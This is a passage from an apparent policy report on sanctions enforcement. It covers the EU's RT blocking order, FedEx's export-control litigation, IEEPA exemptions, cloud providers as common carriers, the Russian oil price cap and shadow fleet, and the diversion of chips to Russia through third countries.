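- to prevent or ease exceptional or temporary congestion

The European Commission has proposed moving parts of the regulation into a new Digital Networks Act, but the 2015 rule still governs.

The exception for legislation mattered within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In March 2022 the EU amended its sanctions to forbid anyone to broadcast or distribute content from the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. Internet providers needed to know whether they could comply, since the open internet rules otherwise barred them from blocking websites. BEREC (2022), the body of European telecoms regulators, told them they could, because the sanctions counted as legislation under the exception in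 Article 3(3). It also interpreted the obligation as covering every website belonging to the listed outlets.

The rules left Finnish providers little choice about whether to block RT. According to a memo from the Finnish regulator, Traficom, the sanctions obliged operators to block rt.com and all its subdomains, but an operator could not decide for itself to block a site merely because another operator had been ordered to. A provider that blocked RT on its own initiative on the day of the invasion would have broken the net neutrality rule, even though the sanctions made the same block compulsory within two weeks.

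Users could still reach the sites after the order. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024), a measurement study, found that providers mostly interfered with the domain name system, the directory that turns a website's name into a numerical address. A user can get around this by switching to a different directory service. The study also found that blocking varied widely across the EU and that nobody effectively policed mirrors, which are copies of a banned site at a new address. Mirrors evade a list of banned domains much as newly registered companies evade the Entity List.

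Confusion over who should act may have contributed. Traficom read the sanctions as binding operators directly, but according to an audit described in Advanced Television's *Auditing the EU's ban of Russian state media* (2025), each member state is expected to order its providers to block the sites. An operator waiting for a national list of domains and a regulator waiting for operators to act on the regulation could both think they were complying.

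### FedEx and the contents of the parcel

After paying two penalties, FedEx tried to establish that a common carrier is not responsible for export violations it knows nothing about. In 2011 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accused it of six violations for carrying goods to Syria, the United Arab Emirates and China without the required licences, and FedEx settled for $370,000. In 2017 BIS alleged another 53 violations, involving aircraft parts and other equipment sent to a French company that BIS connected with Iran's military and to a nuclear research institute in Pakistan.

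Both recipients had been on the Entity List for years. According to BIS, FedEx's screening software raised an alert only when a recipient's name exactly matched the full name on the list, so a matching address was not enough. FedEx paid $500,000 and agreed to outside audits.

FedEx sued the Commerce Department in June 2019, weeks after BIS put the Chinese technology company Huawei on the Entity List. FedEx argued in its complaint that the rules "essentially deputize FedEx to police the contents of the millions of packages" (quoted in Barrett 2019, *We Are Not Law Enforcement*). It handled about 15 million parcels a day. It could compare names and addresses with a list, but whether a sealed box needed a licence depended on what the contents were, where they came from and how they worked. Some controlled software would escape notice even if an employee opened the box. FedEx also cited the public's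 expectation of privacy in sealed parcels, according to FreightWaves' *FedEx is now the world's policeman, lawsuit says*.

FedEx also argued that the rules were unfair because a customer who shipped goods to a listed party was liable only for doing so knowingly, while the carrier was liable whether or not it knew. FedEx said its only safe option was to return every parcel addressed to anyone on the Entity List, including the many that were legal. The government answered that a carrier wanting an exemption should ask Congress for it, according to FreightWaves' *Dismissal sought for FedEx export control lawsuit*.

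FedEx first lost *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The judge found it reasonable to expect more of carriers than of customers, because carriers are "repeat players" with the knowledge and scale to deal with the rules. FedEx appealed, arguing only that BIS had exceeded its powers under the 2018 export control statute.

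The D.C. Circuit rejected that too in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). Congress has exempted export control decisions from ordinary judicial review, so FedEx had to show that BIS had plainly exceeded limits set by Congress. The court considered such a claim unlikely to succeed, calling it "essentially a Hail Mary pass".

The statute says that no person may "cause or aid, abet" a violation. It requires wilfulness for criminal penalties, and some neighbouring provisions require knowledge or intent, but it does not mention state of mind for civil penalties. The court inferred that Congress had left out such a requirement on purpose. BIS's predecessors had removed "knowingly" from the regulation in the 1980s, and Congress kept the regulation in force in 2018. The same court had upheld strict liability for "causing" a violation in 1993, in a case about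 Iran Air.

FedEx's best reply was that "aiding and abetting" normally implies knowledge of the wrong. The court found that American states disagree about how much knowledge is needed, and that the common law has no settled answer when the underlying offence is a strict liability offence. It added that courts should defer to the executive on national security.

The court decided only that BIS's reading was not plainly wrong, which is an easier standard to meet than being the best reading. *Loper Bright*, which a court relied on to strike down net neutrality rules, probably doesn't help carriers here because it concerned ordinary judicial review, which Congress has withdrawn for export controls.

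A courier that flies unlicensed AI servers to a listed company can therefore be penalised even if the paperwork described them as kitchen equipment. Its status as a common carrier is no defence. BIS does consider ignorance when it sets the penalty. Its guidelines treat recklessness and repeated conduct as aggravating factors, and the D.C. Circuit noted that an isolated mistake made in good faith often leads to a warning letter or no action. The 2011 settlement came to about $62,000 per alleged violation and the later one to about $9,400, both far below the $250,000 per parcel that FedEx's chief executive had complained of.

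Liability on this scale gives a carrier good reason to do cheap checks well, such as looking for near matches of names, shared addresses, and forwarders standing in for the real recipient, but much less reason to open boxes. Resellers who set up a new company with a clean name and address will pass the cheap checks, and strict liability doesn't give the courier the information it would need to catch them. Still, the courier can hold or return a suspicious shipment while it has the box, on grounds that would not let Denmark stop a tanker.

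### Information and American emergency powers

Most American sanctions programmes rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets the President, after declaring an emergency, prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The act's *Presidential authorities* section in the U.S. Code also bars courts from holding anyone liable for acts done in good faith to comply with these orders. A carrier that refuses a customer in good faith because of an IEEPA order therefore cannot be held liable for breaching its duty to serve.

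The same section bars the President from using these powers to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format or medium. Ordinary travel and humanitarian donations are also exempt, although the President can override the exemption for donations in some circumstances. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §1702* shows that the exemptions were still in the Code in 2026.

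The exemptions restrict what a president can do by emergency order, but Congress can still legislate within the limits of the First Amendment. A president could hardly use IEEPA to copy the EU's order against RT, because a news site consists of information. In 2020 federal judges relied on the exemptions to block the Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok. Congress passed a law against TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

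The exemption offers little to a buyer of chips, because a processor is a physical good that BIS controls under the export control statute. Someone who rents computing power from abroad has more of an argument, since only data crosses the border. But the Treasury has long read the exemption as covering works that already exist, not services performed to order, and training a model on rented chips looks more like a service. The BIS rule of November 2026 largely avoids the question by attaching its customer checks to the chips in the data centre.

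The exemption for informational materials does not cover certain exports controlled under two sections of an older export law. Congress repealed both sections in 2018 but left the reference to them in place. If the government ever relies on IEEPA to stop the transfer of controlled technical data, such as a chip design, lawyers could dispute whether the exemption applies.

### Freedom of transit on land

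Goods in transit also have a right of passage on land. Article V of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the core treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO), requires each member to let goods cross its territory on their way to or from other members, by the most convenient routes and without discriminating by origin or destination. Like the rule on innocent passage, Article V binds governments.

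The GATT has a broad security exception in Article XXI (reproduced in Jean Monnet Program, 2025). A member may take any action that it "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms or other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or is taken in wartime or another "emergency in international relations".

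Russia used the last of these against Ukraine. From January 2016, Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan could no longer cross the border into Russia by road or rail, according to the panel report extracted in WTO's *Russia* (2019). Ukraine complained that September. Russia argued that once a state invokes the security exception, a WTO panel has no jurisdiction to look further, and it did not defend the restrictions under Article V.

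The panel disagreed and examined for itself whether there was an emergency, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2019) explains. It found that one had existed between the two countries since 2014. It let Russia judge what its security required, as long as the measures could plausibly serve that purpose, so Russia won. The case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* records that Ukraine would otherwise have shown a prima facie breach of the right of transit, and that neither country appealed.

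On this reading, a government can close its roads to one hostile neighbour's goods as long as the emergency is real, but UNCLOS does not let it do the same in its territorial sea.

Article V does not entitle China to buy American chips, because it covers goods in transit and not sales, but it could matter in a third country that the chips pass through. Suppose Malaysia wants to hold a crate of servers travelling by road from Singapore to Thailand because the United States suspects they are going on to China. Malaysia has no emergency in its relations with any of these countries. It could argue that the servers will indirectly supply a military establishment, but it would need some evidence, and a purchase by a commercial AI company might not be enough. Customs rules would be easier to use, because Article V lets a state require goods in transit to pass through the proper customs house and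 delay them if they break its customs rules. Malaysia could therefore delay the servers if a smuggler had declared them as something else.

### Whether a cloud provider is a common carrier

Under current US law, a cloud provider is not a common carrier. In the net neutrality case, all sides agreed that services people reach over the internet are information services, and the FCC's description of those services included cloud computing. The Communications Act bars the FCC from treating information services as common carriage, so cloud companies could have kept choosing their customers even if the FCC had won. The EU's Article 3 likewise covers internet access, not the computers a customer rents through it. A provider that cannot establish who owns a prospective customer can decline the business, subject to its contracts and to general rules such as competition law.

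Several American scholars want to regulate the cloud more like a utility. Ramzanali (2025), in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, points out that Amazon has 29 percent of cloud revenues, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent, and that regulators supervise similarly concentrated industries, such as banking and telecommunications, much more closely. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, make the argument for AI as a whole. They find concentration both within and across the layers of the supply chain, and trace it to the technology itself. Their earlier policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania 2023), warns that concentration can chill investment, harm users and threaten national security. The utility-law tools they draw on include duties to serve customers on equal terms.

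The case for a duty of equal treatment is most persuasive where a cloud company competes with its own customers or has a stake in their rivals. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* describes a developer who builds an application on Amazon's cloud with free introductory credits, finds that the AI models offered there are limited, and then learns that Amazon charges a fee to move data out. Equal treatment, together with limits on such fees, would address this.

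A duty to serve all comers would do less about another worry, raised by Tech Policy Press, that dependence on a few firms creates single points of failure, since the same firms would still run the data centres. The duty would also be difficult to apply when chips are scarce. If every advanced chip in a data centre is already in use, customers would have to queue, and a regulator would have to decide who goes first.

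A duty to serve would also change customer screening. At present a provider doesn't have to prove anything to turn away a new Malaysian company that wants thousands of chips and is vague about its owners. Under a strict duty, the provider would need a legal ground for refusing, and suspicion might not be one. Finnish internet operators already need a legal ground to block websites.

A legislature could avoid this by writing customer checks into the duty to serve. Banks refuse accounts to people who won't identify themselves, and a cloud law could likewise make proof of identity, ownership and intended use a condition of service, with a right of appeal for customers wrongly refused. The law would also have to protect the provider. If Congress combined a duty to serve with the strict liability that FedEx faced, a cloud company could be sued for refusing a customer and fined for accepting the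 same one. IEEPA's protection for firms that comply in good faith is an obvious model.

Utility regulation might even improve screening if it came with standard records of who used how much computing power, which a regulator could inspect. The broader antimonopoly programme would weaken screening if it spread the market among many smaller providers, because a customer refused by one would have more others to try.

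## Enforcing sanctions on tankers that may not be turned back

A coastal state generally cannot stop a passing tanker because of the oil on board. When governments set out to cut Russia's oil income after its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they mainly restricted the companies that serve tankers. The G7 countries, the EU and partners such as Australia (the G7+) forbade their firms to ship, insure or broker Russian seaborne oil unless it sold at or below a set price. The cap on crude was $60 a barrel from 5 December 2022, and caps on refined products followed two months later, at $100 for expensive ones such as diesel and $45 for cheap ones such as fuel oil (Kaca and Pastucha, *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure*, PISM, 2026).

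### How the price cap was meant to work

The coalition considered banning these services but decided against it because Russia supplied 11 to 13 percent of the world's oil, and losing much of it at once would have raised prices everywhere. The cap was meant to keep Russia pumping while it earned less from each barrel. Kaca and Pastucha put Russia's break-even cost at about $30 a barrel, so at $60 it still had a reason to sell. The EU, Britain and the United States had banned most of their own imports of Russian oil, and the cap mainly governed oil bound for buyers such as India and China.

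Suppose a Greek-owned tanker with London insurance loads crude at Primorsk for India. Its owner and insurer need evidence that the cargo was sold at or below the cap, and they risk penalties at home if it wasn't. Denmark can let the ship through the Great Belt without weakening the cap. The design relied on Western firms holding much of the business. According to Kaca and Pastucha, companies based in Britain and the United States provide 90 percent of the liability insurance that ships carry against spills, wrecks and injuries.

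But the cap also gave Russia a reason to find other ships. If the market price is $80 and the cap is $60, a seller that doesn't need Western services gains up to $20 a barrel, or $14 million on a medium-sized tanker carrying 700,000 barrels. The revenue Russia loses to the cap therefore depends on how many tankers and insurers it can find outside the coalition.

In September 2025 the EU and Britain, without the United States or Japan, lowered the crude cap to $47.60. They also agreed to reset it every six months to 15 percent below the average Russian price, which lowered it to $44.10 in February 2026. Then the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. The price of Urals, Russia's main export crude, rose from $58 in February to $87 by June (Euronews, 2026), so the next reset would have raised the cap. In July the European Commission (2026) announced that the EU had suspended the resets for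 a year to keep Russia from benefiting from the closure. The cap stays at $44.10, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU Council adopts 21st sanctions package against Russia*.

The freeze also increases the reward for evasion. Russian oil sold for an average of $102.70 a barrel in October, according to the Kyiv School of Economics' *Russia Chartbook* (2026). At that price, a 700,000-barrel cargo of crude sells for about $41 million more than it would under the cap. A cap just below the market price would have let Russia earn more on each barrel it shipped lawfully, but it would also have given shipowners less reason to stop using Western services.

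### How the shadow fleet escapes the cap

Shadow fleets existed before the cap. Iran and Venezuela built theirs from the early 2010s, largely by buying tankers 15 to 25 years old that were close to being scrapped. Russia used the method much more heavily after 2022. Mainstream owners sold many of the ships around the time of the EU embargo, often for well above scrap value.

Shell companies hide who controls a ship, which makes it hard to identify anyone to fine. In November 2026 the EU added the managers of three companies that own sanctioned tankers to its sanctions list. *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions* (Schuler, 2026) reports that several of the tankers used to belong to the Russian shipping company Sovcomflot or its associates, and that the EU believes the links persist.

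Owners also change flags. KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) found 41 tankers that had carried Russian oil under the flag of Equatorial Guinea since December 2025. Twenty had switched from the flags of Cameroon or Sierra Leone, and 12 have already switched again, mainly to Russia's flag. Forty of the 41 had been sanctioned by at least one government.

Shadow tankers take insurance from Russian or little-known companies, and they may switch off their tracking signal or broadcast a false position. Some transfer cargo to another ship at sea, which helps obscure where the oil came from. FleetLeaks' *Russia Shifts Oil Exports to Sanctioned Tankers in September* (2026), citing the tracking firm Windward, reports that 33 cargoes were transferred at least once, about 8 percent of the month's exports by volume. Transfers can also have ordinary reasons. None of the five supertankers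 carrying Russian crude had loaded directly at a Russian terminal, but ships of that size need deep-water terminals.

Pushing a tanker out of the London insurance market deprives Western governments of information as well as control, because a tanker with a London insurer has to leave records there. Expelling a bank from SWIFT has much the same effect. KSE Institute could not establish a destination for 47 percent of the shadow fleet's shipments in October, or for 61 percent of those from the Baltic.

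### The size of the fleet

The shipbroker BRS put the shadow fleet at 1,140 oil tankers in August 2025, over 18 percent of the world total, according to Braw (2026), *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever*, a paper for the Atlantic Council. The monitoring service TankerTrackers.com counted 1,480 that December. The two counts come from different lists, so the fleet did not necessarily grow by 340 ships in four months. Estimates of the number of tankers in the world also differ. BRS's percentage implies at most about 6,300, while Kaca and Pastucha use roughly 7,500.

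| Period | Tankers | Who and what the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | About 200 or 600 | Estimates of the worldwide shadow fleet in Braw and in Kaca and Pastucha |
| January 2021 to November 2023 | More than 1,600 | Braw: every tanker that had worked in the "opaque market" at any time in the period |
| August 2025 | 1,140 | BRS: shadow oil tankers worldwide |
| December 2025 | 1,480 | TankerTrackers.com: active ships worldwide, including those serving Iran and Venezuela |
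| April 2026 | At least 700 | Kaca and Pastucha: ships dedicated to Russian oil |
| October 2026 | 184 | KSE Institute: shadow tankers that Russia used that month |

The last figure is the most useful for judging enforcement against Russia because it excludes ships that were idle or working for Iran and comes with an export volume. The 184 tankers carried 3.6 million of the 5.4 million barrels a day that Russia exported by sea, and 93 percent of the tankers were more than 15 years old.

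### What evasion costs Russia

The most visible cost is the discount. From 2015 to 2021, Urals typically sold for $1 to $3 less than Brent, the main international benchmark. In October 2026 the discount was $22.30, according to KSE Institute. If it applied to all the oil the shadow fleet carried, Russia gave up about $2.5 billion that month (3.6 million barrels a day × 31 days × $22.30).

Evasion accounts for only part of this. Russia lost its nearest large market when Europe stopped buying, and the remaining buyers can bargain harder because there are fewer of them. American sanctions on the main Russian producers also made their oil riskier to buy.

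Russia pays for ships and freight as well. Kaca and Pastucha report that stricter enforcement in late 2025 and 2026 led to longer routes, bottlenecks and premiums for many intermediaries. These costs are harder to total because private owners and traders pay many of them and recover them through their prices. Chinese managers handled 39 percent of the shadow fleet's exports in October and Russian managers 26 percent, so what an exporter loses on freight may be income for another Russian firm.

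### Checking flags and boarding ships

Western governments first pressed Panama, Barbados, Cameroon and other flag states to remove sanctioned shadow tankers from their registries. Eswatini, a landlocked country in southern Africa, apparently discovered that a private outfit was running a fraudulent registry in its name.

Many ships that lost their flags sailed on under false ones. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, which tracks Russian fuel exports, counted 15 ships without a valid nationality in December 2024 and 138 in July 2025, according to PISM's *The results and limits of European states' interventions* (2026). Other totals are higher, probably because they cover more than the Russian trade. Windward counted more than 300 shadow vessels with a fake flag or none in January 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *European Nations Warn Shadow Fleet Shipowners to Play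 By the Rules* (2026).

Removing a ship from its register gives a navy grounds to board it, though the removal alone does not stop the ship. In the same month, 14 coastal states reminded owners in a joint letter that using two flags also gives a navy grounds to board. Once on board, officers can also ask about insurance, safety and pollution papers.

PISM counts 18 actual or attempted interventions against oil tankers between December 2024 and August 2026. France, Sweden and Operation IRINI, an EU naval mission in the Mediterranean, carried out most of them. The interventions usually ended in a temporary detention, a fine or proceedings against the captain.

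Detaining a tanker may change little. Estonia released the Kiwala in 2025 after the crew had fixed most of its faults and Djibouti had agreed to flag it for a few days. That September, France stopped the same ship, by then called the Boracay and supposedly registered in Benin. In March 2026, a French court convicted its captain, in his absence, of failing to obey the authorities' instructions.

Boardings have continued farther from the Baltic. The Moscow Times' *French Navy Boards Russia-Linked Tanker in Indian Ocean* (2026) reports that the French navy boarded a tanker there in October. The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026) reports that EU forces boarded the Midag in the Mediterranean on 13 November, confirmed that its flag was false and let it sail on. The EU's naval operation IRINI may inspect such ships but has no authority to detain them in EU ports.

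The 18 interventions over about 20 months average less than one a month, while 68 shadow tankers worked the Baltic route in October 2026 alone. Yet the threat of intervention had a large effect on how owners register their ships. According to PISM, CREA's count of falsely flagged vessels fell from 138 to 48 in the year to July 2026. CREA's own bulletin, *July 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026), gives 46 for the end of July. A later bulletin, *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026), gives 40 for the end of October and reports that those ships carried only 3 percent of the shadow fleet's Russian oil.

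The boardings also shifted tanker traffic. After Britain detained the tanker Smyrtos in June 2026, some ships began to avoid the British exclusive economic zone. Tanker traffic near the German coast grew after Sweden's detentions, and other ships took the longer route around Africa, partly for fear of Ukrainian attacks. Yet shadow fleet exports from Baltic ports were 23 percent higher in October than a year earlier.

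PISM recommends that states inspect and detain more tankers and coordinate more closely. Coordination would make it harder for owners to pick the most lenient coast, but every detention is expensive. The state has to provide a berth, supervision and services for an old tanker that may leak, then try to recover the money from an owner it may not be able to identify. Taking the ship permanently requires a much stronger legal case than detaining it. PISM knows of only one case, in which Swedish courts allowed a vessel that had carried stolen Ukrainian grain to be transferred to Ukraine.

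### Ports and insurance papers

The EU's port ban covers Russian-flagged ships and every ship on the EU's sanctions list. According to Vlasyuk and Hilgenstock, it also covers ships that dropped the Russian flag after 24 February 2022 and ships certified by the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping, so an owner can't escape it by moving a ship out of the Russian registry. But the ban has little effect on tankers bound for Asia, which don't need EU ports.

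Denmark has found a way to carry out port inspections at sea. Brian Wessel, the head of the Danish Maritime Authority, told Braw that his inspectors checked 122 ships this way in 2025 and detained five. To avoid inspection, sanctioned tankers stopped anchoring for services. Denmark still recorded 292 crossings by sanctioned ships that year, about as many as in 2023 and 2024. The inspections have made the voyage less convenient and given Denmark better data, but have not reduced the traffic.

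Officers can ask more ships about their insurance because they can do it by radio. Estonia had asked more than 500 vessels for proof of cover by April 2025, and Britain more than 600 by January 2026. A refusal can help put a ship on a sanctions list. Many ships used to offer worthless certificates, but more now have real policies from Russian companies that are themselves under sanctions. In October, 78 shadow tankers, or 42 percent, had Russian insurance.

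That may be better than a forged certificate, but a coastal state still can't be confident that a sanctioned insurer in Moscow would pay for a clean-up. Brookings' *Stiffening European sanctions against the Russian oil trade* proposes persuading flag states to require adequate insurance. This could work with Sierra Leone, whose flag accounts for 19 percent of the shadow fleet's shipments, but it has little chance with Russia, which accounts for 44 percent and depends on these ships to sell its oil.

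### Listing ships and the firms behind them

Sanctions lists include far more ships than navies can board. Kaca and Pastucha count 582 ships on the EU's list in December 2025, 761 on the United States' and 555 on Britain's, with more than 1,300 different ships on sanctions lists overall. Many ships were therefore on one list but not another, and could still trade with firms that follow only one government's rules. The EU's list grew to 673 ships with the package of July 2026, according to Latvia's Foreign Ministry.

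Sanctions cut a listed tanker off from Western ports and services, but listed tankers have kept carrying Russian oil. Sanctioned shadow tankers carried 53 percent of Russia's seaborne oil in July 2026 and 60 percent in October, according to Wickenden's bulletins. Some of the rise may only reflect longer lists, since the percentage goes up whenever a government lists a ship already carrying Russian oil.

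The EU has begun to sanction the businesses that keep such ships operating. On 16 November 2026 it listed 12 people and 101 companies and other bodies, including ship managers in Dubai, the Moscow firm Balance Insurance, and nearly 50 Russian banks and financial institutions. Since July it has also been able to list vessels that refuel or tow shadow tankers.

How much this achieves will depend on how easily Russia can replace each firm. Setting up a new shell company takes little time, and a ship can change managers between voyages. An oil terminal is much harder to replace, and the November list includes one near St Petersburg. But the EU can directly do only two things: freeze assets within its reach, and forbid its citizens and firms to deal with those listed. A ship manager in Dubai with no European bank, client or supplier therefore loses little.

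### Sanctions on sellers and buyers

American sanctions can do more than European ones because foreign companies fear losing access to the US financial system. In October 2025 the United States blocked transactions with Rosneft and Lukoil, two of Russia's largest oil companies, and threatened to penalise foreigners who dealt with them. Kaca and Pastucha report that these measures significantly hampered both companies abroad. In January 2026 India's imports of Russian crude fell 12 percent, led by the Jamnagar refinery, which paused them completely, according to CREA's *January 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026).

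The pressure did not last. On 5 March, after the attack on Iran disrupted oil supplies, Washington gave India a one-month licence to buy Russian oil. A week later it licensed worldwide sales of Russian oil already loaded on ships, and in April it extended that licence. India's imports of Russian crude set records in June and July. In October both India and China spent more on Russian fossil fuels than in any month since at least January 2022. KSE Institute names the state-controlled Indian Oil Corporation as the leading identified buyer of shadow fleet crude from August to October, and Rosneft as the leading seller.

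The threat to buyers seems to have worked for as long as the United States was willing to carry it out. Nobody had to board a ship, and a large refinery can't change its name and flag the way a tanker can. But the decision rested with one government, which reversed it when oil became scarce. By October the American and Russian presidents had agreed that Russia would supply more than 300,000 tonnes of diesel to American and other markets, although none of it reached a US port that month.

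Since January 2026 the EU has also banned fuel that refineries elsewhere make from Russian crude. Wickenden still counts 12 shipments to EU ports in October from refineries that process Russian crude, down from 18 in July. When a refinery buys crude from several countries, customs officers have to work out which crude went into a particular cargo of diesel.

### Reflagging and naval escorts

Russia answered the boardings by putting its own flag on the tankers. In October 2025, 20 Russian-flagged shadow tankers delivered 6 percent of the fleet's Russian oil, and a year later 62 delivered 47 percent, according to Wickenden. Reflagging sped up over the summer. FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026), citing Lloyd's List Intelligence, reports that 86 ships linked to the shadow fleet joined the Russian register between the start of July and early October.

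A Russian flag is valid, so it removes the best legal ground for boarding. Vlasyuk and Hilgenstock say Russia had long tried to avoid using its own flag because doing so makes it answerable for the ships' safety and pollution. They also argue that refiners, banks and traders lose an excuse, since a neutral flag used to let them avoid asking what they were handling. This is plausible for a cautious bank, but the record purchases in October suggest that the main buyers don't much mind the Russian flag.

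In January 2026 US forces boarded a Russian-flagged tanker, showing that a flag is not complete protection. They had chased the ship, the Bella 1, across the Atlantic after it broke through the American blockade of Venezuela. During the chase it changed its name to Marinera and registered in Russia, and a Russian warship and submarine came to escort it. Russia did not respond meaningfully to the boarding. Braw explains that the US relied on alleged links to terrorism, since sanctions alone do not authorise a seizure, and she cites two legal scholars who find the American rejection of the Russian flag hard to accept. European states that want to stay within the law of the sea could not easily follow the American example.

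Russia's naval escorts have also done more to make states cautious than to stop individual boardings, because a country will often let one old tanker pass rather than risk a confrontation with Russia. Russian warships and aircraft now accompany tankers through the Baltic and the English Channel, and Estonian authorities saw machine-gun positions on a gas carrier owned by Gazprom, the Russian state gas company. PISM finds only one case in which Russia directly prevented a detention, that of the Jaguar in May 2025. But Estonia has been more cautious since, and Braw thinks fear of retaliation helps to explain why Denmark detains so few ships.

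### Volume shipped and revenue lost

The cap's designers wanted Russian oil to keep flowing, so steady exports alone would not show that the cap had failed. Russia's total oil exports fell by about 10 percent between 2022 and 2024. In August and September 2026 they dropped to 6.5 million barrels a day, the lowest since the full-scale invasion, then recovered to 6.8 million in October. Ukrainian drone attacks contributed more to the recent fall than European inspections did. In October, Russia still loaded 38 percent less refined product than a year earlier, and Tuapse, once its fourth-largest port for refined products, had loaded none since August.

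Russia's budget revenue from oil and gas fell before the Iran war, from 9.1 trillion roubles in 2021 to 8.48 trillion in 2025, which Kaca and Pastucha calculate as a drop of a third after inflation. They attribute much of the drop to sanctions but also cite lower world prices and Ukrainian strikes, and they say the available data do not let them measure how well the sanctions worked. The $22 discount is better evidence of an effect, though it reflects the embargo and the sanctions on companies as well as the cap.

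In 2026 higher oil prices more than offset these losses. According to CREA, Russia's income from all fossil fuel exports rose from €464 million a day in January to €754 million in October, although the price cap was lower than in 2025. Revenue from seaborne crude reached €352 million a day, the highest in data going back to January 2022.

Russia's budget revenue from oil and gas, however, was 17 percent lower in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier. The Insider's *Russia’s oil and gas revenues fall 17% in 2026* (2026), citing Reuters, attributes the fall to Ukrainian attacks and a stronger rouble, which means that dollars from oil buy fewer roubles. High prices also oblige the state to pay refiners more for selling fuel cheaply at home, as KSE Institute's figures for October show. The fall in budget revenue is therefore weak evidence that the cap is working.

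The cap can still affect oil that moves with Western help. Tankers that G7+ firms owned or insured carried 37 percent of Russia's seaborne oil in October, when the average price was more than twice the cap on crude. Some of this trade may be lawful, because the caps on refined products differ from the cap on crude and some cargoes may have sold for less than the average. The rest suggests that sellers are misstating prices, or that shipowners and insurers are not checking them.

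Wickenden estimates that a crude cap of $30, with lower product caps and full enforcement, would have cut Russia's seaborne oil revenue by €3.4 billion, or 25 percent, in October. The effect is limited because the cap applies only to the 37 percent of oil that uses G7+ tankers. Cutting the price from about $103 to $30 would remove roughly 70 percent of the revenue from that oil, or about 26 percent of the total.

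CREA now wants to replace the cap with a ban on all maritime services for Russian oil, because firms would no longer have to check a price that sellers can falsify. The EU proposed such a ban for crude in early 2026, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Energy's *Sanctions monitoring report January 2026* (2026), but was still using the cap in July. On KSE Institute's figures, tankers outside the shadow fleet carry about 1.8 million barrels of Russian oil a day. If a ban took effect now, with the Strait of Hormuz still largely closed, Russia would have to find other ships for most of that oil or leave it unsold. The coalition chose a cap in 2022 to avoid an oil shortage of this kind, and Kaca and Pastucha recommend a ban only once the oil market has stabilised.

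## Tracing goods that reach Russia through third countries

Russia also depends on imports, and the electronics in its missiles and drones are much harder to trace than oil because they fit in a parcel. Ukraine's National Agency on Corruption Prevention found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons and traced 72 percent of them to the United States, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). Many are cheap microcontrollers and other chips of the kind used in cars and household appliances.

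New parts are still reaching Russia. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) reports that a Geran-4 drone shot down over the Kyiv region contained American chips dated March 2026. The chips reached the drone's builders within nine months of manufacture, so they cannot have come from a pre-war stockpile.

### When transshipment becomes diversion

Transshipment means sending goods to their destination through a third country, and much ordinary trade moves this way. A container from Rotterdam may change ships in Dubai on its way to Kenya, with papers that name the Kenyan buyer throughout. Transshipment becomes diversion if the goods go to an unauthorised buyer, place or use.

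Suppose an American distributor sells 10,000 microcontrollers to a trading company in Hong Kong, which says it supplies a local appliance maker. The sale may not need a US licence. If the trading company then resells the same microcontrollers under a new invoice and flies them to Moscow, it does need one, because US controls on Russia cover many everyday components.

A Hong Kong customs officer who sees the box usually has no power under local law to stop it. Hong Kong applies UN sanctions but not those of individual governments, and Russia can veto any UN sanctions against itself. Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires all states to control the transshipment of items related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but not ordinary microcontrollers. If the goods are only in transit, the WTO's rules on freedom of transit are a further reason to let them through.

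A Hong Kong customs officer can act if the trader has lied on the customs declaration, so a careful smuggler fills it in truthfully and lies to the American seller instead.

Checks are lighter still in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia, which belong to the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union that includes Russia. Goods that have cleared customs in one member state can move to another without normal border formalities. Lorries from Europe to Kazakhstan also often cross Russia, and some of their cargo may stay there.

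### The main routes

Turkey is the main route for EU goods that reach Russia through third countries. The German research institute ifo estimates that 36 percent of the European military goods reaching Russia pass through Turkey, 23 percent through China, 16 percent through Hong Kong and 10 percent through the United Arab Emirates (UAE) (De La Feld, 2026, *European weapons still reach Russia. More than a third pass through Turkey*).

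China supplies far more than any other country when goods of every origin are counted. The EU, the United States, Britain and Japan share a list of 50 "common high priority" (CHP) types of goods that Russia's arms industry needs. The second edition of the KSE Institute's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) puts China's share of Russia's imports of these goods at 25 to 30 percent before the war and 75 to 85 percent now. The Kiel Institute's *Endgame* (2026) attributes to China about three quarters of the increase since 2022 in Russia's imports of sanctioned military components.

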